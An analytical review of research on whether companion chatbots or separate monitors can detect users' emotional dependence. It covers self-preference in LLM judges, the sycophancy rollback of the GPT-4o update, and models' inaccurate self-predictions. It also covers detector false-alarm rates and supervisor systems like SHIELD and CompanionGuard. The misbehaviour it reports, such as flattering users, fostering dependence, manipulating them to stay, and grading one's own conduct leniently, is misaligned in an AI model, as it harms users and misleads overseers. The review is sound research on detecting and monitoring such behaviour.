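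Newer models have the same tendency in a setting closer to a companion chat. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, so the answer's quality couldn't explain the difference. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight favored their own.

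Ansari and colleagues then had each model play a doctor in 200 conversations with a simulated patient. When the models ranked the transcripts, they placed their own 0.53 to 0.62 positions higher than outside judges did. This effect didn't clearly change as the visible conversation grew from two turns to eight, though eight turns is very short compared with months of evening conversations.

A fresh context may not solve the whole problem. The judges in this experiment were already reading from outside the conversation, with no labels showing which transcript was theirs, and they still favored themselves. Telling them who had written each answer to the physicians' questions slightly weakened their self-preference.

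*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) reports a similar result for eleven models that handle both images and text. Each model graded conversations from all eleven, including its own. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the conversation and the general leniency of the judge, all eleven still favored themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest model gained 12.9 points from grading itself. Judges also varied so much in general leniency that the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of model to grade.

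Self-preference may depend on style or on shared opinions. In Chae and colleagues' story task, where no model's prose was visible, it disappeared in blind ratings once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and set aside two judges whose scores barely varied. On each criterion, at least 81% of those judges' scores fell on two neighboring points of the scale. A model with firm views on how to comfort people will write replies that follow those views, and approve of them when it reads them later. That would raise its rating of its own conversations even if it had no special regard for itself. (Some judges also favor models from the same family, so a different model's name doesn't guarantee independence.)

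It is hard to predict how much self-preference would distort a rating of dependence. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, the models judged how well the doctor had performed. An assessor of dependence judges the user, who corresponds to the patient, and could think highly of the chatbot's replies while noticing that the user has stopped seeing her friends. Self-preference should distort the assessment more when the assessor has to decide whether the chatbot contributed to her withdrawal.

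### Training on users' approval

The closest thing a model has to a stake is its history of rewards in training, since it earns no fee. During reinforcement learning, a developer has the model write replies, scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If part of the score depends on what users like, the training favors replies that please them, including some that work against their interests.

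OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the resulting concerns. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

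OpenAI's checks failed to catch the sycophancy in its GPT‑4o update. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test to confirm this, and it sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

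Experiments have since shown why users' approval is a poor guide. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but on average the models told them they weren't in 51% of cases.

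The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic one became more confident that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2026 article in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people in all and reaches the same conclusion about a single conversation.

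People may be willing to come back just because they enjoyed the conversation, so this measure doesn't establish the "dependence" claimed in the title. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to measuring dependence.

The researchers randomly assigned people either to talk with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks or to be in a control group that used no AI.

 

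*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that people's dealings with each other suffered by comparison. This could plausibly lead to dependence, because someone who finds her friends more tiring than she used to will choose the chatbot more often.

Sycophancy can bias a model's judgment of whether a user is dependent on it in either direction, depending on what the user seems to want. A user who hopes to hear that she is fine will probably get reassurance, while one who says he is hopelessly addicted to his chatbot may get agreement, even if he uses it for 20 minutes a week. In both cases, self-attribution bias should make the model judge its own conduct more favorably. A fresh instance that reads the transcript has no user to please, but it has had the same training.

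### What models know about themselves

A developer could also ask the model whether it has been flattering a user. The answer is useful only if models can describe their own behavior accurately, and recent tests suggest that they mostly can't.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine kinds of test and asked each model to predict its own results. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, and other models gave similar denials. Across all the tests, the correlation between what models predicted and what they did was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

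Giving a model its own past results raised the correlation to 0.19. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave the same results to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, it predicted better, with a correlation of 0.28, so having produced the results was no advantage.

Models also described themselves too favorably. They predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general", by 15 percentage points on average, yet their answers about agents in general predicted their own behavior at least as well as their answers about themselves. Larger models were not detectably better at this. Therapists overrate themselves too, but unlike the models, they can remember their past cases.

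Other studies have found similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.09 between models' answers to a personality questionnaire and people's ratings of how the models behaved. Raters could easily tell cautious models from less cautious ones, but the models' reports of their own caution didn't indicate how cautious they were.

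In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether changing a question would change their answer. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said that adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem would make no difference. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Overall, models had some skill at such predictions, and training improved it. Zeng and colleagues doubt that the improvement came from special access to the models' inner workings.

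There is better evidence that models can sometimes detect their current internal states. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity without changing the visible text, and the model's reports depended on the alteration. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats some reports as introspective, but warns that others are confabulations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for part of this work. It argues that a model trained to describe its own activity does so better than other models because it already works in the right internal format, which needn't involve introspection. The overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

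Even perfect introspection would be of limited use to a model assessing its relationship with a user. It might usefully reveal that the model was slanting its answer to please her, but not whether she has stopped phoning her sister. To assess a pattern that developed over several months, the model would do better to read the transcript, as an outsider would.

### The test nobody has run

Khullar and colleagues studied code and computer tasks. They note that the tasks were simple and that they did not test long, realistic interactions with many turns. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. For assessing dependence, the most important limit is that the models rated actions they had taken, such as forwarding a document, while a companion chatbot would have to rate a person's condition.

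The bias could be weaker in that case, because a user can become dependent on a chatbot that has done nothing wrong, and admitting the dependence wouldn't reflect badly on the chatbot's replies. It could also be stronger, because a patch is a single action, while a companion's transcript may contain thousands of affectionate replies that would all look worse if the user were dependent. Nobody appears to have published a direct test.

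A test of whether models go easy on their own conduct would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would collect three ratings of each user's dependence, from 0 to 10, for a set of companion conversations, using the same written criteria. The model that took part would give its rating at the end of the conversation. A fresh instance of that model and a model from a different company would each give theirs after receiving the transcript as a document. The researchers would compare all three ratings with labels from people who had read the same transcript.

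The participating model must have written its side of the conversations, or the test could miss the bias, as tests on other models' code did. This rules out some convenient material, such as the conversations between people and their companion chatbots that *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined for signs of emotional dependence. One participant told her chatbot that talking to it made her sad because she seemed to have nobody else. Such transcripts would be very useful for training the human labelers, but a model that had not written the replies would be assessing another system's conduct.

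Who asks for the rating also matters. If the request seems to come from the user, a lenient answer could be sycophancy toward her. In the main version, the developer should therefore ask for the rating and promise that the user won't see the answer. A second version in which she asks would show how much difference her presence makes.

The model should rate both how dependent the user is and how much the chatbot's replies contributed. If it goes easy on itself, it should underrate the second more than the first. A model that rated both too low would miss the dependence altogether. One that recognized the dependence but underrated the contribution of its own replies could still be useful for deciding whom to ask about it.

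The participating model and its fresh instance have the same weights and the same text, so any consistent difference between their ratings must come from the position of the conversation. A comparison with a different model is harder to interpret because some models judge more harshly than others. Each model should therefore rate the other's conversations as well as its own, as in Ansari and colleagues' study, so that the researchers can subtract each model's general severity.

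The conversations should include people who chat every evening and are doing well, or a model could score highly by calling all heavy users dependent. Researchers should also rate shortened versions of each conversation to test whether the model becomes more lenient as its replies accumulate. They should count refusals too. Khullar and colleagues excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, but a companion that won't discuss its part in a user's dependence has failed to assess the relationship.

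The computing would cost little, since a few hundred conversations would probably be enough. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 pairs of ratings could reliably detect a fairly small difference. Good labels would cost more, because at least two clinicians should read each conversation without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers should report how often the clinicians disagree, and should also interview some users and give them a questionnaire.

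If the fresh instance agreed with the clinicians much better than the participating model did, a developer could fix much of the problem by moving the assessment to a new conversation. If only the other company's model agreed with them, the developer would need a different assessor. If all three agreed with the clinicians but the interviews contradicted their assessments, the problem would be the transcript rather than the assessor.

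## Whether dependence can be seen in the conversation

An impartial assessor can still misjudge the woman in the example if her messages leave out the relevant facts. They may show that she is fond of the chatbot and confides in it, but she may never mention that she has stopped seeing people, or has tried to quit and failed.

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, a 2026 study by Nguyen, Li and colleagues, is the most detailed test of what a transcript reveals. They used chat histories that adult users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier research project. They excluded 41 storytelling transcripts because a line written for a fictional character is weak evidence about the person writing it. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

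### Fourteen behaviors in 114 transcripts

Nguyen and colleagues used earlier research to identify 14 behaviors that might indicate overreliance and that a reader could recognize in a single message. Some are mild, such as when users tell the AI about their private lives, treat it as a genuine companion or trust its personal advice. Others are closer to dependence, such as when users claim that the AI understands them better than people do, say they no longer need to talk to others, or go back to it after trying to stop. The researchers also listed 35 harms that can arise from a relationship, such as a loss of autonomy, and recorded these separately to see whether the behaviors and harms occurred together.

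At least three annotators labeled each transcript, message by message, and the majority decided each label. At least one of the 14 behaviors appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. About 61% of those messages came from five transcripts. Twelve transcripts (10.5%) contained a harm.

Sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a companion made up 62% of all the instances, and a companion app invites people to do both, so the 63.2% is not the share of users who were dependent. The more worrying behaviors were rare. Claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable appeared in five transcripts, remarks about no longer needing other people in five, and compulsive return in one.

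The annotators found one of the listed harms, dependency, in six transcripts (5.3%). That count may be too high, since one of the examples is a woman thanking her chatbot for making her feel better. Some of the other harms had little to do with dependence. One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and was hurt and angry when it responded by asking his name. Another user said that talking to a chatbot had made them realize how lonely they were, which could be useful to learn.

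Many of the transcripts were also too short to show dependence developing. Only 63 participants' files had usable dates and times, and half of those files covered less than about two and a half hours.

### What the detectors caught and missed

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the same behaviors. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, none of which had taken part in the chats. For each behavior, a model received a definition and one message, with up to five messages before and after it for context, and answered yes or no. In some versions it also received seven worked examples.

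The main score was F1, which combines the share of a detector's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The researchers called a detector satisfactory if it scored at least 0.70 on the behavior itself and at least 0.80 when they averaged its scores for "yes" and "no" answers. At least one detector qualified for 12 of the 14 behaviors. The best one for claims that the AI was unique scored 0.957, so it would probably flag the woman's remark that only her chatbot understands her. Treating the AI as a genuine companion was the hardest of the 12 to detect, at 0.700, because affection for a chatbot reads much like ordinary friendliness.

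Every detector missed every case of the other two behaviors, compulsive return and no longer needing other people. These behaviors come closest to the usual definition of dependence as compulsive or exclusive reliance, so missing them would be strong evidence against the detectors if there were more examples. There was only one example of compulsive return, so missing it shows almost nothing. Missing all five remarks about not needing other people is more informative, because a detector that could catch half of such remarks would miss all five only about 3% of the time. Five remarks are still very few, and the human annotators agreed less about these two behaviors than about most of the others.

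Some of the successes are just as uncertain. One detector scored a perfect 1 on remarks about feeling less alone, but the test included only seven such remarks, from four transcripts. For each behavior, the researchers also chose the best of many combinations of model and prompt using the same messages on which they reported its score. This makes the results look somewhat better than a developer should expect on new conversations.

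The biggest problem for practical use is that the test sets contained one real case for every four other messages. Suppose a detector catches 90% of claims that the AI is unique and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. Given 20 such claims and 80 other messages, it would make 18 correct flags and 4 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be right. But the annotators found only 16 such claims in 12,726 user messages. On those messages, the same detector would make about 14 correct flags and 635 false ones, so only 2% of its flags would be right.

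The 5% is invented. Half of the other messages in the test sets were deliberately difficult, so a real detector might make fewer mistakes on ordinary conversation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their scores don't show how precise the detectors would be in normal use.

### What happens away from the chat

A better detector would still have only the text of the conversation. A conversation counts as showing compulsive return, for instance, only if the user tells the chatbot that she has trouble stopping, and many people would have no reason to mention it. Nguyen and colleagues expect usage records and users' reports to be better evidence of compulsive use and lost relationships.

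Some Reddit posts, apparently written by teenagers, describe things that a transcript leaves out. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analyzed 3,930 posts about relationships with AI companions. One user described talking to a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. The times of the messages might show the late nights, but not the neglected schoolwork or the lost contact with people. Another user did well in several hard classes, but neither the transcript nor the report card would show that they felt no happiness about it and kept thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

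People can also spread a relationship across several accounts or apps. One user copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters, so anyone reading just one account would see only part of the relationship. Another built a replacement for the platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return.

One of the clearest signs of dependence is distress when the chatbot is unavailable. A user reported having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. The chatbot can't observe this distress as it happens because there is no conversation during an outage, and the user may not mention it afterward.

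A user's silence can also mislead an assessor. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion chatbot over more than a year. After an update made the companion colder, the user felt rejected and grieved, then left for good. An assessor who saw only the company's records might mistake that departure for recovery from dependence.

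These accounts can't show how common such experiences are. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased the posts to protect the people who wrote them. The researchers inferred the posters' ages by having a language model look for clues such as references to exams and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model selected were teen-relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the teen-relevant posts.

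### The case for the user's own judgment

The woman in the example knows most of what the transcript leaves out, including whether she still phones her sister, whether she uses two other chatbots, and how she felt the last time the service went down. She is also best placed to answer a questionnaire item quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), which asks people whether they feel uneasy, anxious or upset when they can't use AI chatbots.

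She also has some say in what counts as a problem. Reliance becomes dependence partly by reducing a person's autonomy, and whether a nightly conversation does this depends on what she wants to do with her evenings. An outsider who thinks she should prefer human company may be expressing his own preferences. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that labeling behavior as overreliance can encode assumptions about how people ought to find support or divide intimacy between humans and machines.

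Researchers rely heavily on people's own answers to measure dependence. Clients fill in the scales for dependence on a therapist, and users fill in most of the scales for dependence on AI. Anyone who claims that a detector identifies dependence more accurately than users do has to check it against another measure, often a questionnaire that users completed.

When users disagree with a measure, the measure may be wrong. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* reports that young adults' accounts of their own behavior didn't match some current ideas of AI dependence, especially those based on time spent. Some of the young adults may have been deceiving themselves, but hours are a poor measure of dependence anyway. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with Claude, also doesn't count long or intensive use as dependency without other evidence.

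The main objection to relying on a person's own answer is that she may be deceiving herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts self-deception as part of emotional dependence, and someone who says she could stop anytime may never have tried. That is a good reason to check her answer against other evidence, but not to disregard it, because if denying dependence counts as a symptom of it, nobody can be found healthy.

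Users who know they are dependent may still conceal it. Some people in Namvarpour and colleagues' study worried that others would see them as morally lesser for using AI companions. Users may also have a practical reason to hide dependence. One user who had managed their mental health with an app lost access to it for being a minor. A teenager who expects a similar lockout after admitting dependence has a strong reason to deny it.

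How much people conceal therefore depends on who asks and what happens after they answer. Some users said they could tell a chatbot things because no real person was there to judge them, so they might also be franker with it about dependence than with a parent or a clinic, though this is an untested guess. Asking about specific recent events should help either way, as with the questionnaires that therapy clients complete.

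### Comparing conversations with self-reports

If neither transcripts nor users' own accounts are fully reliable, researchers can compare the two. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which reports a study of ordinary ChatGPT users and a randomized trial.

The researchers wrote 25 automated classifiers for emotional content. Each classifier was a question put to a language model, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness or possible dependence, or whether a message used a pet name. The classifiers labeled more than 3 million conversations without any person reading them. The researchers also showed users a short survey and received 4,076 replies, but they could compare answers with labels for only about 400 people.

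In that group, users who called ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of loneliness, affection or a search for support. So conversations do contain some evidence of how people regard the chatbot. But a person can consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it, and people who answer a pop-up survey may differ from those who close it.

The trial was Fang and colleagues' four-week experiment, which included questionnaires about dependence itself. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They applied the same classifiers to 31,857 of the participants' conversations. Participants who had reported more loneliness at the start showed more emotional cues in their chats. Self-reported emotional dependence and problematic use, first measured after a week, showed no similar pattern.

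This is a good reason not to treat emotional language as a sign of dependence, but the trial was not a very sensitive test. After the first week, participants scored an average of only 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5, so there was little dependence to find. The researchers had also told about a third of them to discuss personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, so some of the emotional language reflected those instructions.

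Time spent was more informative. In a more detailed analysis of the trial, Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT longer each day reported more dependence at the end, after accounting for their earlier scores. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The heaviest users as a group became significantly more dependent and socialized less.

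Usage is still a weak guide to any one person. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of -0.217 between total time using ChatGPT and the change in how much people socialized, so time accounted for less than 5% of the variation. People who socialized less to begin with also used ChatGPT slightly more, so heavy use may partly result from isolation rather than cause it.

In their March 2025 analysis, Fang and colleagues also found that, among heavy users, conversations about non-personal topics were associated with more dependence than open-ended ones. If this is right, a detector that looks for emotional confessions could miss people who become dependent while asking for help with their budgets. The effect was small, but after accounting for time spent, people assigned personal topics also reported slightly less dependence than people who could discuss anything. This difference faded with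 longer daily use.

Both studies are limited as evidence about long relationships, since four weeks is a short time and nearly all the data on dependence came from self-reports. The researchers also asked participants before and after the trial whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) uses the answers as its most direct evidence that relying on AI for support leads people to rely on it more, but cautions that stated preferences may not match behavior.

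A newer and much longer study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. A transcript may not show this loss of human contact.

The researchers corrected statistically for the 63% of participants who did not return, though no correction can fully replace the missing answers. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. The study's outcome was well-being rather than dependence, so it can't show whether anyone could have predicted dependence from the chats.

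### Screening a million users

As in the earlier screening example, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the base rate is low, meaning that few of the people being screened are dependent.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of these users are dependent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would make 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones per million weekly users, so about 12% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 150 dependent users.

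For half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 740 of the users who aren't dependent. A developer can usually reduce false alarms by making a detector stricter, but then it misses more dependent users.

The same detector's flags are much more likely to be right where dependence is more common. If 5% of a companion app's users were dependent, it would make 45,000 correct flags and 9,500 false ones per million users, so 83% of its flags would be right. The assumed 5% is close to the 5.3% of donated transcripts in which Nguyen and colleagues found dependency, but people who donate their chats may not resemble other users, so the study doesn't establish the app's true rate.

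OpenAI's 0.15% figure is also uncertain. It describes attachment, which is broader than dependence, and OpenAI estimated it from conversations, which is difficult to do accurately. Suppose OpenAI's method caught 90% of attached users and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest. If the true share were about 0.06%, the method would flag 0.15% of all users, and two-thirds of those flags would be false. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

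There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of the same kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still uses OpenAI's figure. More recent surveys mostly count emotional use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for example, cites an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. That is more than 50 times OpenAI's figure, but most of those people may be using AI in ways no riskier than talking through a bad day.

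### Repeated signs

Dependence lasts, so a company could wait for a second flag before acting. Suppose it screens the same million users again a week later. If the detector's mistakes are independent from one week to the next, it flags 1,215 dependent users both times but only about 100 others, so about 92% of the repeat flags are right.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A woman who calls everyone "darling" will call her chatbot "darling" next week as well, and may set off the detector both times. The benefit of waiting depends on how many wrongly flagged users the detector flags again:

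| Wrongly flagged users who are flagged again | Correct repeat flags | False repeat flags | Share of repeat flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 1,215 | about 100 | 92% |
| 10% | 1,215 | about 1,000 | 55% |
| 50% | 1,215 | about 5,000 | 20% |

With another week's wait, the detector misses 285 dependent users instead of 150, and those it detects get help a week later.

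Repeated checks help only if the company requires more than one flag before it acts. If a single flag in ten weeks is enough, and the detector's mistakes are independent, the company will act on more than 95,000 healthy users, and fewer than 2% of the people flagged will be dependent. Long conversations create the same problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages will flag at least one message in about 40% of harmless conversations with 50 user messages. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers could be biased in this way, because one positive message was enough to label a whole conversation.

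A pattern over time should be more informative than a count of flags. If a user starts by sharing her day, later calls the chatbot the only one who understands her, and then mentions canceling plans to talk to it, the order makes each remark more worrying. OpenAI says that recognizing risks that emerge only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge.

Trends can also mislead. Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but increased for a small group. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives, such as a breakup, had caused the increase. A user flagged during an unusually bad week will also tend to look better later, even if nothing has changed, because such weeks are rare.

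Collecting a second kind of evidence may help more than reading the same kind again. Suppose the company asks each flagged user a few factual questions about sleep, friends and attempts to cut down. If 70% of the dependent users and 5% of the others give worrying answers, 945 dependent users and about 500 others would still be flagged, and 65% of those flags would be right. These rates are again invented, and the company would miss 405 dependent users who concealed the problem or didn't recognize it. But users can report things that aren't in the transcript. For example, a user who writes affectionately but isn't dependent can explain that she saw her friends on Saturday.

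How accurate a flag needs to be depends on what the company does with it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone shouldn't justify a drastic one. With the rates in the first example, about seven of every eight flagged users would not be dependent. Asking all eight how they have been spending their evenings would do little harm, but cutting off their access or alerting their families would wrong most of them.

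## The case for a separate monitor

The argument for using a separate monitor is that a developer can decide what it reads, when it reads it and how readily it raises an alarm, without changing how the chatbot talks to people. The monitor still usually has to work from the same incomplete text as the chatbot.

A monitor has no earlier replies to defend. GPT-5 rated its own patches with almost perfect accuracy once researchers moved them into a fresh context, and a monitor always starts from one. It also has no user to please, because its rating can go to the developer's software rather than to someone like the woman who asked her chatbot whether she relied on it too much.

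A separate monitor can also read across sessions. A chatbot's memory feature typically saves whatever helps it continue the conversation, such as the name of the user's sister. A monitor could receive every message the user sent over several months, along with the time of each one.

The most practical advantage of a separate monitor is that a developer can test and adjust it. Suppose people have agreed on labels for 1,000 old conversations. The developer can run the monitor on all of them, count its mistakes, change the threshold and try again before the monitor affects any users. This is harder with the participating model, because a model that judges other systems' transcripts well may still judge its own too leniently. Making the chatbot more suspicious would also change how it talks to everyone, including people who are fine.

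### A fresh copy of the same model

The monitor closest to the conversation is a new instance of the same model. When the conversation ends, or when a user asks a question like the woman's, the developer's software gives the new instance the transcript and written criteria and asks for a rating. If the software holds the chatbot's reply until the rating arrives, the rating can affect the reply.

Having a new instance read the conversation takes very little computing. In the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, users' messages averaged about 20 words and the AI's replies 38. At those lengths, an evening of 30 exchanges comes to less than 2,000 words, which the new instance has to read once.

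However, the new instance has the same weights, so it may approve of replies it would have written itself. It also receives only one conversation, which may cover one evening out of sixty.

### A second model that screens every message

A developer can instead have a second model check each message as it arrives. In *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tested this with an evaluator they call a chaperone. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment to a persona, such as a viewer's attachment to a television host.

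Rath and her colleagues had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial relationship with the chatbot. In another ten, the chatbot flattered the user but no such relationship formed, and the last ten had neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then went through each conversation one message at a time, with all the earlier messages included, and judged five separate times per message whether the relationship was parasocial. Under the main rule, the system would block the conversation only if all five answers were yes.

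The researchers chose this strict rule because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. A false alarm interrupts a harmless conversation, whereas a missed sign only delays detection, since the evaluator looks again at the next message. They also tried two looser rules:

| "Yes" answers needed to block | Parasocial conversations blocked | Flattering conversations blocked | Other conversations blocked |
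|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strict rule made no mistakes, and on average it caught the parasocial conversations within 2.2 messages. Six of the ten blocks came after a reply from the chatbot and four after a message from the user.

A perfect score on 30 conversations, 10 parasocial and 20 harmless, is weaker evidence than it sounds. An evaluator that catches only 75% of parasocial conversations would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. One that wrongly blocks 10% of harmless conversations would block none of the 20 about 12% of the time.

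The conversations were also too easy to judge. If an evaluator can recognize a parasocial relationship after two messages, the signs must have been there from the start, whereas real dependence may take months to develop. Claude both wrote and judged the conversations, so the evaluator may have partly been recognizing Claude's own picture of a parasocial relationship. Rath and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic dialogues and evaluators from a single model family.

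They also asked about parasocial relationships, a broader category than dependence, so this system might well block a man who is fond of his chatbot but still sees his friends every weekend.

I find the looser rules more informative than the perfect score. They caught no additional cases, and nearly all their additional false alarms came from conversations in which the chatbot flattered the user. Companion chatbots flatter people a lot, so a monitor that flags flattery as attachment could raise many false alarms.

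Blocking is also a drastic response. In one case the evaluator would have acted on the user's opening message, before the chatbot had said anything. The message ended, "You're the only source I trust now." Someone who writes that and then finds the conversation closed has lost the one source they trust. Rath and colleagues also allow for rephrasing the chatbot's reply instead, which seems much better.

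Screening every message takes much more computation than reviewing a conversation once at the end. If there are 60 messages in an evening, rereading the whole conversation after each one means processing about 30 times as much text, and asking for five answers each time raises that to about 150 times. Rath and colleagues point out that under the strict rule the system can stop at the first "no", which in a harmless conversation will usually be the first answer.

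### Supervisors that judge the chatbot

Other researchers have built supervisors that check the chatbot's replies instead of the user's condition. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, made one called SHIELD by giving instructions to an ordinary language model. SHIELD reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, then does nothing or adds a warning. It looks for replies that encourage over-attachment or isolation, cross boundaries, take part in abusive role-play, or manipulate the user into staying.

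The researchers put 100 prompts to five chatbots and collected 498 replies. A team member with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of them inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of those 64 (59%) and 22 of 433 appropriate replies (5%).

SHIELD's results depended heavily on its instructions. It caught 59% of the bad replies with full definitions of each problem, 47% with brief keywords, and 30% with only the names of the problems, though it also raised fewer false alarms with the shorter instructions. A developer can therefore change the wording to adjust roughly how strict the monitor is, but has to test each version to see its effect. The choice of model mattered too. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built to screen for unsafe content, caught none of the 64 bad replies.

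SHIELD's test had only one annotator, and each conversation was a single exchange. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single exchange can miss problems that appear later. In that study, a language model played users with many different backgrounds and tried to push ten companion models into bad conduct such as manipulation or control. On average, the conduct being tested for appeared in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven. In 84% of the seven-reply conversations that went wrong, the bad conduct began after the first reply.

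A supervisor that has passed a test on opening replies hasn't been tested on most of the failures it is meant to catch. The results don't show that companions behave worse as a conversation goes on, though. A model with a 9.8% chance of failing at every reply would fail at least once in about half of all seven-reply conversations, and the companions failed in a smaller share than that.

Liao and colleagues used these failures to train a supervisor called CompanionGuard. They cut each failed conversation just before the first bad reply and labeled that part safe, then added the bad reply and labeled the result unsafe. The two examples differ by one reply, which should teach the supervisor what went wrong. CompanionGuard's F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.68, well above the 0.37 of a general-purpose safety model from OpenAI. However, CompanionGuard was trained on conversations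 with simulated users and may do worse with real ones.

EmoGuard, introduced in *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), intervenes less visibly. It reads the conversation after every three turns and sends advice to the chatbot, which then adjusts its replies. One component looks for distress, another looks for distorted thinking, and a third suggests where to take the conversation. A fourth combines their output.

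Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on simulated patients who talked to Character.AI characters, including a domineering CEO and a character possessed by a demon. GPT-4o played the patients and filled in a depression questionnaire for them before and after the conversations. With EmoGuard, the share of patients who got meaningfully worse fell from 9.4% to zero for the CEO and from 4.2% to zero for the possessed character. However, they also give the starting rates for these two settings as 29.2% and 8.3%, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If each setting had 24 conversations, as in their earlier evaluation, 4.2% is one conversation.

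They measured depression, which is different from dependence. A companion that becomes gentler and more constructive may make a user less depressed while also being harder to leave.

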